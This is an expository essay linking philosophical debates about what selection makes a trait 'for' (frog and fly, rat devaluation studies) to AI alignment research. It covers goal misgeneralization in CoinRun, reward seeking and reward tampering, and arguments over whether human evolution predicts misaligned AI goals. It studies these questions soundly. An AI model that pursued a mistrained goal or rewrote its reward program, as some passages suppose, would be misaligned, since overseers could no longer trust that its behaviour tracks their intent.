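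A state in the frog's brain triggers its tongue, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether that state represents a fly or a small dark moving thing. The answer determines whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions, which their supporters usually trace to selection. On this view, the history of selection among the frog's ancestors should determine what the state represents.

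Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't settle whether a frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. Whenever an ancestral frog caught a fly, it also caught a small dark moving thing, so both descriptions fit the same snaps and the same number of offspring. Each description explains equally well why the snapping mechanism spread.

Fodor later made a much broader argument against the theory of natural selection. He argued that claims about what selection is *for* could be true only if somebody did the selecting or if there were laws about which traits are fitter. He held that neither condition is met, since Mother Nature doesn't exist and no law says that being large is better than being small. Sober replies that these are claims about causes, for which biologists often have excellent evidence, as when pests become resistant to DDT. He adds that there are laws once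 we specify the environment. For example, if mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of each. Fodor had also conceded that the way the toy works determines which property it sorts by, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same for selection.

This seems a good answer to the broader argument, but it doesn't settle the frog case. The redness of the balls had no effect on where they ended up, whereas the fly's darkness and movement triggered the frog's tongue, and its nutrients then kept the frog alive. Both the fly's appearance and its nutrients helped cause the frog's success, so there was selection for responding to dark specks as well as for getting food.

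Philosophers who want a single answer have to choose a link in this chain. Artiga reports that Millikan chooses food. The mechanism detects flies only because they are food, and if they had not been, frogs would have evolved to detect something else that was. Neander prefers an answer closer to the small dark moving thing that the frog's visual system responds to. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore misrepresented it on Millikan's view, while on Neander's it has seen the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food.

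If we reason like Millikan, it is hard to justify stopping at food. Goode and Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that if food had not increased fitness, there would have been no selection for catching it either. By the same reasoning, the frog represents "something that increases fitness", and so does every other animal, whatever it is looking at. They responded by accepting several descriptions, so that population geneticists can say that the frog detects things that increase fitness, ecologists that it detects flies, and neuroanatomists that it detects moving dots. Artiga objects that this makes what the frog represents depend on who is studying it, which abandons the attempt to explain representation by facts about the frog.

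He also thinks that the argument for food misapplies Sober's distinction. The two cases do differ. We imagine a different ball for the toy and leave the toy alone, but for the frog we imagine different flies and then a different frog, which has evolved other eyes to catch them. What the imagined frog would detect tells us little about what the actual one detects. Rosenberg (2013) accepts Fodor's argument and concludes that the content of mental states is indeterminate.

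A simple calculation shows how selection for food could produce an animal that responds to specks. Suppose that 100 dark specks pass a frog in a day and 95 of them are flies. A fly supplies 20 units of energy and a snap costs 1. A frog that snaps at everything and a frog that can recognise flies would gain

all specks: 95 × 20 − 100 = 1,800

flies only: 95 × 20 − 95 = 1,805

The second frog gains 0.3% more. If the better eyesight takes more than 5 units a day to maintain, selection will favour the frog that snaps at everything. If all 100 specks were flies, better eyesight would bring no benefit.

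### The coin at the end of the level

Machine learning researchers can retrain a system under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs with different flies. The researchers also write the selection criterion themselves, so there is no dispute about what was rewarded.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and has to avoid deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network so that choices that lead to more reward become more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still played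 competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation while it pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers watched the agent play, it went past the coin and kept jumping against the far wall. Without the comparison, 59% might have looked like a partial success. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that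 Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires the agent to get a low reward but doesn't specify what counts as low.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall, where the coin had always been, or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The rest of the network learns from a component called the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So one part of the network had learned to move right and another to assign high value to the wall, although the reward had only ever been for the coin.

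Moving right was how the agent got to the coin, so it was more like the frog's response to dark specks than like the redness of the balls. In training, an agent that moved right could have earned the same reward as one that looked for coins, so the reward gave no basis for selecting one over the other.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests what besides selection can shape an agent's goal. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the training method or the details of the images.

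"Move right" may not have been a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues give a test of whether a path is better explained by an agent trying to get somewhere or by a device that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. On a grid of squares, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had constructed these paths to illustrate each kind of behaviour, so the result shows that the test can separate clear cases, not that the CoinRun network had a goal. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments.

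### How often the coin has to move

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was placed. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it somewhere within a region in the top right corner, the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

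Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the levels. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each of these. Its average loss is therefore at most α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible score, such an agent is good enough whenever

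α ≤ ε

If the cheese is moved in 1% of levels and the tolerance is 0.02, training could produce a mouse that never looks for cheese. The frog that wastes 5 units of energy on pellets survives for much the same reason.

The theorem shows only that this *can* happen. In experiments on three maze tasks, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal in two tasks until about 10% of the levels were informative, while 1% was enough in the third.

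Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success when an adversary searched for training levels with high *regret*, the best possible score minus the agent's score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. But in a more complex task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly. The method also needs a way to find or generate informative levels, and a reward that is correct in them.

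These experiments changed only the mixture of levels. The criterion stayed the same, since the mouse was always rewarded for cheese and never for reaching the corner. What an agent learns from a criterion therefore depends on the situations in which it has to meet that criterion.

Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's proprietary algorithm. It examined unrewarded levels in which the coin had been moved and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person then chose between two pictures, one of which showed the agent getting the coin. After that single choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that tried to satisfy both hypotheses without the human choice. The method is hard for outsiders to check, but the human choice clearly supplied information that the training reward had not.

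### Pressing a lever for food

The CoinRun agent at least seems to be trying to get somewhere. But a trained response can continue without a goal, and psychologists can test for this.

Suppose a hungry rat gets food when it presses a lever. It presses more often because food follows, much as a variant becomes more common because of its effects. The rat may be pressing to get the food. Or the food may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without expecting food. While the food is still attractive, the rat behaves the same way in either case.

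Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two possibilities by making the food unattractive. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For some of the rats, they then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When all the rats were later allowed to press the lever without receiving pellets, those that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others.

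The final stage had to take place without food, because if pellets had arrived, the rats could have stopped pressing simply because each press now produced something nasty. Without pellets, the rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the pellets. Their doing so is good evidence that they had been pressing to get the pellets.

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found in 1982 that devaluing the food made rats press a lever less after moderate training but not after extended training. Food had shaped the pressing of both groups, but it was a goal only for the moderately trained rats, which pressed less once the food had lost its appeal. If Adams was right, applying the same criterion for longer can turn behaviour that has a goal into behaviour that doesn't.

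Okasha explains that Dickinson later proposed two requirements for goal-directed action. The action must be sensitive to whether the animal currently wants the outcome, which devaluation tests. It must also be sensitive to whether the action causes the outcome, so if pressing a lever stops producing food and some other action starts to, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a desire without grasping what causes what.

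Psychologists disagree about how reliably extended training produces habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* says researchers have replicated the effect repeatedly in animals and humans. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people, including attempts to replicate what it describes as the only method that had produced habits in healthy people by overtraining. In that method, participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos in one session or in six sessions over three days, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it.

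Results with rats are mixed too. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluing the food significantly affected rats trained for 16 sessions but not those trained for 2 or 8. That conflicts with the classic account, in which pressing starts out goal-directed and later becomes habitual. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, drinking alcohol just before the test still reduced rats' lever pressing for alcohol after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive to this with further training, and others less.

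These results make it risky to infer from the amount of training that an action is a habit. They cast less doubt on using devaluation to test whether an action has a goal, although an experiment that finds no effect may have been too insensitive to detect one. They also strengthen the case against inferring the goal from the selection criterion, since rats trained with the same kind of reward can respond quite differently to devaluation.

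A rat presses a lever to get food, not to reproduce, even though its appetite evolved because it helped its ancestors reproduce. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about people, who care more about things such as food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward if they learn from a substitute. Food is a useful substitute because it arrives soon after the action that produced it, whereas a rat would starve before it could learn from the number of its grandchildren.

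A substitute can also continue to guide behaviour after it has stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it needed only half of them to open all the chests.

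### Equal fitness, different insides

Devaluation works on rats because a researcher can change what they want and watch what they do. Some philosophers would say that the behaviour is only evidence, and that a system needs the right kind of internal organisation to have a goal of its own. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) uses simulated evolution to show that selection for the same task can produce quite different internal organisation.

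Her animats are simulated creatures with small networks of logic gates for brains. Blocks fall towards them one at a time, and the animats have to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. An animat's fitness is the number of blocks it handles correctly. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced animats that never made a mistake. In 6 of those 13, the brain had recurrent connections, which let signals return to parts of the network that had helped to produce them.

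Albantakis compares two animats with perfect scores. In the first, signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. In the second, two internal elements affect each other. She measures the difference with Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory. Roughly, Φ is the information about a system's own past and future states that is lost when the system is divided into parts. It is zero for the first animat's brain and above zero for the pair of elements in the second. She concludes that only the second animat contains a unit with its own boundary that could in principle have a goal. She doesn't claim that this unit has a goal, and thinks that goals of its own would require far more internal machinery.

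She also considers whether an animat might represent its goal. One measure is how much information its internal states contain about its surroundings beyond what its sensors currently register. A camera would score zero, however many pictures it took. Animats with more elements than these two, in a similar task, reached only about 0.6 bits, so they seem to have managed without storing much about the blocks. A higher score wouldn't settle whether an animat represents its goal, because an observer may be able to read information from a brain that the brain itself doesn't use.

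The argument about ownership depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers reject. The theory also has the odd consequence that a thermostat by itself would have a Φ of zero, because signals go from its sensor to its heater and return only through the air of the room. Powers would say that this loop through the room gives the thermostat its purpose. But someone who rejects Φ can still accept a weaker conclusion. If having a goal depends on a particular kind of internal organisation, a perfect score doesn't show that the system has that organisation. Albantakis found that a harder task, with blocks of four sizes, led to more integrated brains, so selection may sometimes favour integration without requiring it.

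Simulated evolution can also produce something that meets a criterion without trying to do anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects dozens of researchers' stories about simulated evolution. In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would evolve ways of walking or wriggling. Instead they became tall and stiff and fell over, because a long enough body picks up a good deal of speed as it falls. Sims certainly wanted speed, and the creatures met his criterion because of how they were built, but gravity explains their fall as completely as it explains a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

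## Whether training a neural network is selection or control

Sims's toppling creatures came from simulated evolution, which is designed to work by selection. Most neural networks are trained by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly calculates how to adjust each of the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) to make its errors slightly smaller. Because it works by reducing errors, gradient descent sounds more like a thermostat than like natural selection. Yet people who argue from human evolution to the goals of AI systems assume that gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to hold.

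### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divided what AI researchers call optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can try any of the options open to it and find out how good each one is. A bad option does no harm, because only the final choice matters. A controller gets one path. A heat-seeking missile can sense and steer, but it can't fly to six places and keep the best result, and every turn affects which turns it can make next. (Demski's "controller" is broader than a feedback loop with a set point. It would include someone playing a game of chess.)

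He then went through five examples:

- A bottle cap has no sensors or moving parts. It does one job, in a very predictable way.
- A thermostat senses and corrects. Real ones contain their target temperature, but one could build a similar device with no target in any one place, as Watt did with his governor.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It has no visible target, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings.
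- A guided missile may use a simple model of where its target is, though it probably steers by formula and doesn't compare plans. (Demski wasn't sure about real missiles.)
- A chess program has to play each game one move at a time, so it is a controller. But it chooses each move by examining a great many possible ones, so it has a selection process inside it.

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Of the five, only the chess program clearly qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for something that would. In the paper's terms, the cap has a "purpose", which is what someone optimised it to do,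 but no "goal", which would be something the cap itself optimises for.

The thermostat has no goal in this sense either, because it contains a target but doesn't search. Powers thought having a target was enough to have a goal. Demski objected that the definition also excludes plants and missiles, and thought things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program.

Both classify gradient descent as a search. Researchers don't mind if a network is useless for its first million training steps, as long as it ends up good. But the classification fits a little awkwardly, because gradient descent changes one network in small steps, each starting where the last one ended, rather than sampling networks from across the range of possibilities. Demski answered that a clever search needs something like a controller inside it to decide what to try next.

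Demski tried to draw an exact boundary between selection and control, but none of his attempts satisfied him. The boundary can't depend on how good the feedback is, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. It also can't depend on whether early choices affect later ones. A gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, but Demski counts this as control because each pull costs real money. The best criterion he found was that only the end result matters in selection, but natural selection is a counterexample, since organisms have to survive throughout. He suspected that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a thing instead of two kinds of thing, and admitted he was still somewhat confused.

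In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) applies the distinction to goals. He suggests that a goal is often a model of how someone wants the world to be, rather than a function that scores every possible world. For example, an architect can keep working towards the cathedral she has in mind without being able to say how she would rate a 60% chance of some other cathedral. Ngo thinks people steer this way when they are close to a goal, but select among plans when they are far from it, as a school student who wants to run a large company does. A commenter replied that the student is still a controller in Demski's sense, because he gets only one career. The idea is inchoate, as Ngo says. But if he is right, someone who searched a trained network for a function that scores outcomes, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition suggests, could miss a goal that takes another form.

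### The label as a set point

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label, which is the answer the network should have given. Consider a network with one weight, w, which it multiplies by its input to make a prediction. If the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label, gradient descent gives

change in w = learning rate × (label − prediction) × input

The heater's power was likewise a constant multiplied by (set point − temperature). Suppose the input is 2, the label is 10, w is 3 and the learning rate is 0.05. The network predicts 3 × 2 = 6, so w rises by 0.05 × 4 × 2 = 0.4, and the next prediction is 6.8. The error shrinks by a fifth at every step. If someone changed the label to 4, the weight would come back down.

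In a large network, the change in each weight still depends on the difference between label and prediction, but also on how strongly that weight affects the prediction. Language models use a different loss to learn to predict the next word, but the result is similar. Each step pushes a word's score in proportion to its label minus its predicted probability, where the label is 1 if that word came next and 0 if it didn't.

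Training even avoids the heater's leftover error, because a weight keeps every correction it has received.

So during training, the label works much like a set point. But one set of weights usually has to fit many labels, and these can conflict. If the same input is labeled 10 three times out of four and 0 the fourth time, the prediction settles around 7.5, which matches neither label.

The more important difference appears when training stops. In the first example, the finished network contains the weight, 5, but not the label, 10. If a fault reduces the weight to 4, the network will keep outputting 8, because the training program that compared predictions with labels is no longer running. Unlike a thermostat, the network in this example has no set point that a user can change. During training, it was like the room a thermostat heats, because the training program measured its output and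 adjusted its weight until the output was right.

### Reward as fitness

In reinforcement learning, the network receives a reward after it acts but isn't given the correct answer. Policy-gradient methods then raise the probability of actions that earned more than the average reward. This sounds like selection, and the calculations are similar to those that describe selection.

Take the variant with a fitness of 1.1 that made up 1% of a population with a fitness of 1.0. Now let the two shares be the probabilities that a network chooses action A or action B, and let the fitnesses be their rewards. The average reward is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001. The standard description of selection in continuous time, the replicator equation, is

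rate of change of a share = share × (fitness − average fitness)

The log-odds, ln(share of A / share of B), start at −4.6 and reach zero when A and B are equally common. A's share grows at a relative rate of 0.099 and B's shrinks at a relative rate of 0.001, so the log-odds rise by 0.1 per unit of time, however rare A is.

A network usually gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The log-odds are then the difference between the two scores. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the ordinary policy gradient for such a case, and the right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation. The difference is that it gives the change in the *score* instead of the share:

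A: 0.01 × (1.1 − 1.001) = +0.00099

B: 0.99 × (1.0 − 1.001) = −0.00099

change in log-odds: about 0.002

At this point, ordinary policy gradient is about fifty times slower than selection. It speeds up as A becomes more common, but A would still take about 541 units of time to reach a probability of one half, compared with 46 under selection. Policy gradient is slower because a network that rarely chooses A has few chances to be rewarded for it, whereas a rare variant in nature multiplies at its full rate however few carriers it has.

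The natural gradient removes this handicap because it measures a step's size by how much the step changes the probabilities, not the scores. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), a natural-gradient step multiplies each action's probability by exp(step size × value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a step size of 1, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of exp(1.1 − 1.0), which raises the log-odds by 0.1, exactly as selection does. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) finds the same match with a standard discrete-time replicator equation, provided each action has its own score. In a real network, the actions share weights, so raising one score usually changes others, and the match is looser.

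Ordinary policy gradient also treats ties differently. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed an idealised model that chooses among several fixed policies, a policy being a complete way of responding to inputs. Training drives out every policy that earns less than the best. But if two policies are equally good and one starts out more likely, its lead grows. Suppose that two policies with a reward of 1 have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 goes to a policy with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the scores of the two good policies go up by

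0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15

0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10

and the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to nearly 1.58. Under selection, two equally fit types would keep the same ratio, apart from chance. This could matter a good deal for learned objectives. In CoinRun, moving right and going for the coin could earn the same reward, so a slight initial tendency towards one of them might have grown even though the reward didn't favour it. (The CoinRun network wasn't a mixture of fixed policies, so this is only a suggestion.)

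Barzdukas and colleagues also tried the idea on a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions tagged "A" correctly and refused those tagged "B", and Bob did the reverse. The model answered as each character about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers, using only questions tagged A, and it answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the tag.

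In Sober's terms, there was selection for answering A questions but only selection of refusing B questions. Because the researchers had built in the link between the two, the experiment shows that rewarding answers to A questions can lead to refusals of B questions, but not that training usually has this kind of side effect.

The reward, like the label, was part of the training process. Becoming Alice requires different weights, but none of them has to represent the reward. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that after training, a system's outputs depend on its internal workings and no longer on the training objective. Those workings might include the training objective, a different objective, or none. A network could also come to represent reward and aim at it, but that would be a further fact about the network, which neither equation can establish.

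### Random changes that average to the gradient

Selection also has a more direct link to gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a very simple kind of evolution. Each step adds a small random number to every weight of a single network. If the loss falls, the change is kept. If the loss rises, the change may still be kept, with a probability that gets smaller as the rise gets larger.

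With one weight on a slope, random steps go uphill and downhill equally often, and they would cancel out if the process kept them all. But it rejects some of the uphill steps, so the weight drifts downhill on average. The drift is proportional to the slope, because a steeper slope means that a step of the same size raises the loss more and is more likely to be rejected. Moving in proportion to the slope is what gradient descent does. Whitelam and colleagues find that the average path is the same as that of gradient descent with a learning rate of

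βσ²/2

where σ is the typical size of the mutations and β measures how strict the process is about increases in loss. If it never accepts an increase, the weights still drift downhill, but at a speed of about 0.4σ per step whether the slope is steep or gentle.

The result is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, although in simulations it held approximately for larger ones. It also describes an average, from which any single run will deviate. And it covers one network that mutates, not a population whose members mix their genes, so we can infer little from it about the bears. Still, Buckman argues for a similar view of evolution in general in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Under a few assumptions, Buckman writes, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, and the algorithm that trains neural networks is just a far more efficient way to calculate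 the update.

A process that tries out blind changes and one that calculates a correction from an error can follow the same average path. Where they do, the goals of the finished network can't depend much on which process produced it. They must depend on other things, such as what the process rewarded and in which situations.

### The argument from evolution

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that training an AI system won't give it the goals its makers want. As Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing that a mind came from natural selection or training tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Few people could have guessed from our evolutionary past that we would enjoy ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception.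 By analogy, nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful.

This seems right as an argument against assuming that a selection criterion becomes a goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares want a stronger conclusion. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objects that they barely justify the claim that AI systems will end up with seriously misaligned goals however people train them. The ice cream example supports the claim that we can't predict what an AI will want much better than it supports the claim that the AI will want something alien. Hubinger and colleagues used the same comparison in 2019, with the example of people who decide not to have children. They called it an "evocative analogy" and didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

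Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison altogether. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that methods of controlling the systems' goals fail to keep up with.) He argues that evolution shaped a brain that learns, along with some inborn rewards, and that this learning, rather than evolution directly, produced what each person wants. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. To copy this arrangement, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective didn't mention the developer's own, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process, and never intervene.

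In the case of ice cream, Pope concludes that a person who grew up on the savannah and a person who grew up near a supermarket are two training runs on different data, not one trained system in two places. The difference between them therefore doesn't show what happens when a system leaves its training environment. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that Pope thinks human history supports no one's side, including his own.

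Pope seems right about a fondness for ice cream, which people acquire by eating it. He is less convincing about the underlying taste for sweetness, which seems to be largely inborn. Selection shaped that taste when sweet food was mostly fruit and honey, and it now operates among artificial sweeteners, so the inborn reward is one product of selection in two environments. The CoinRun agent also shows, without any evidence from evolution, that a network can fail to acquire the goal its makers rewarded. Its weights were fixed when the researchers moved the coin, and it ran past the coin anyway. Pope's argument does seriously weaken estimates of how often this will happen, or how badly, that rely on what happened to humans.

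Other critics say that selection never had a single target. When soot blackened the trees around English cities, selection began to favour dark peppered moths over pale ones, and it favoured pale ones again after the air cleared. On this view, "evolution selected people for fitness" is shorthand for selection for many separate traits, including caring about one's children, which most people still do. Training a network against one constant score is then more like selecting for one of those traits, which have lasted. Defenders of the analogy reply that survival explains both changes in the moths, because each colour spread when it hid them from birds.

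The frog problem arises here too. One can describe selection in the moths as favouring dark wings, camouflage or reproductive success. Whether people have "kept" the goals they were selected for likewise depends largely on which level of description one chooses.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* correctly argues that human intelligence was a great success by evolution's measure, since it hugely increased the number of humans. But this shows that people have met the criterion, not that they were aiming at it. A model that keeps scoring well could likewise have some other goal.

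### Which differences bear on goals

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* lists three ways in which evolution fails to fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, although they treat it as one. Evolution is not a separate, identifiable system. Nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness. Evolution can also cycle, as it does in the side-blotched lizard, whose throat colours keep replacing one another in the same order.

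A commenter replied that every analogy involves differences, and that a difference only counts against an argument that relies on its absence. The reply also questioned whether training needs an explicit objective. To find 1/√x, a program can simply repeat

new y = y × (1.5 − x × y²/2)

If x is 4 and y starts at 0.6, y goes to 0.468, then 0.497, then 0.49997, approaching the right answer, 0.5. The line of code never calculates how far y is from that answer. Some reinforcement-learning code probably works the same way, containing the update rule but not the objective. Cycles can also occur outside biology. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so its opponent changed at every step and the best way to play could change too. Because of this example, the original post's writer lost substantial confidence in the post.

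The reply suggests a sensible way to sort the differences, by whether they give a reason to expect different goals from evolution and gradient descent. Evolution is much slower and has no line of code for fitness, but neither fact gives such a reason. The difference Pope points out does bear on goals. Selection changed genes, which build brains that then learn, whereas gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour. A trainer can therefore correct a network's responses to particular situations, which natural selection could never do with a person's.

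*Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent* points out that breeders choose the environments their animals encounter, just as people who train language models choose the text. This makes training more like breeding than like natural selection, and the choice can affect which goals result. Our ancestors never encountered sucralose, so natural selection could not favor those who disliked it. By contrast, researchers moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, which helped agents learn to pursue it. A breeder still sees only what the animal does. A dog that loves its owner and a dog that loves the owner's biscuits may behave the same until the biscuits run out, so the breeder has to think of testing them without biscuits.

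Yudkowsky and Soares stress a third difference, capacity. Their online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, says that natural selection had to fit the information for building a human into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. With so little room, genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights directly and can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so a network can learn to sound friendly without that shortcut. They conclude that even an exact copy of the ancestral environment wouldn't produce human kindness in an AI system.

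The difference is real, but it isn't obvious what it implies. A network that can represent many ways of seeming friendly can also represent what its trainers want in far more detail than any genome could. It might also end up with no single objective. Yudkowsky and Soares make the "wild guess" that one language model from 2024 was an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with a lot of overlap and coherence between them. Such a network could meet its training objective very well and still not satisfy the requirement that a goal be one definite thing.

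## Whether trained models pursue their reward

A network that pursued its own reward would have one definite goal, the criterion that shaped it. Rats have no concept of reproductive success, so selection could hardly have made them want it. But language models learn from text that includes a good deal about rewards and how developers use them, so a language model could at least represent its own selection criterion.

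### Pizza and the reward button

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system successfully trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. His example is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts are about reward. But someone who went out thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would have that thought strengthened too, and might gradually come to care about reward for its own sake.

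Turner also imagined a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and carrying rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press the button. It may even have a motive to avoid it, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button and neglect the rubbish.

The essay originally claimed that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022 and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. His main point still holds, since a robot can become more likely to pick up rubbish without wanting reward.

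He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would choose the reward without the pizza. The definition is behavioural and doesn't require the agent to represent reward explicitly. Researchers can test whether an agent meets it by separating reward from the task.

Turner argued that although training selects agents for high reward, it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. As in the frog problem, several descriptions fit what was selected for, and reward is one of them.

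In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the environment to plan. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates his claim more cautiously: a policy trained by current methods does not *necessarily* act to maximise the reward function. A commenter there distinguishes between what the reward function measures, such as coins collected, and the number itself, which an agent could raise by rewriting the program that calculates it. An agent might maximise either, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was not maximising coins collected or the number itself.

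### Systems that do track reward

AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching for positions with a high estimated chance of winning. Because its reward measures winning, its reward function guides every move. Turner's restriction excludes planning systems like this one, but critics answered that model-free training can produce a system that works out for itself how to get reward.

Suppose that one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that they occasionally swap places. A network with no input can only learn a fixed preference, say for the left machine, and after a swap it goes on choosing the left until more training changes its weights. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can do better if it also receives a record of its recent rewards. Say that there is a 1% chance that the machines have just swapped. A loss is four times as likely on the bad machine as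 on the good one, so after k losses in a row the odds that they have swapped are

(0.01/0.99) × 4ᵏ

which comes to 0.65 after three losses and 2.6 after four. A player who goes for the likelier machine will change after the fourth loss. Ordinary policy-gradient training can produce a network that behaves in roughly this way with its weights frozen.

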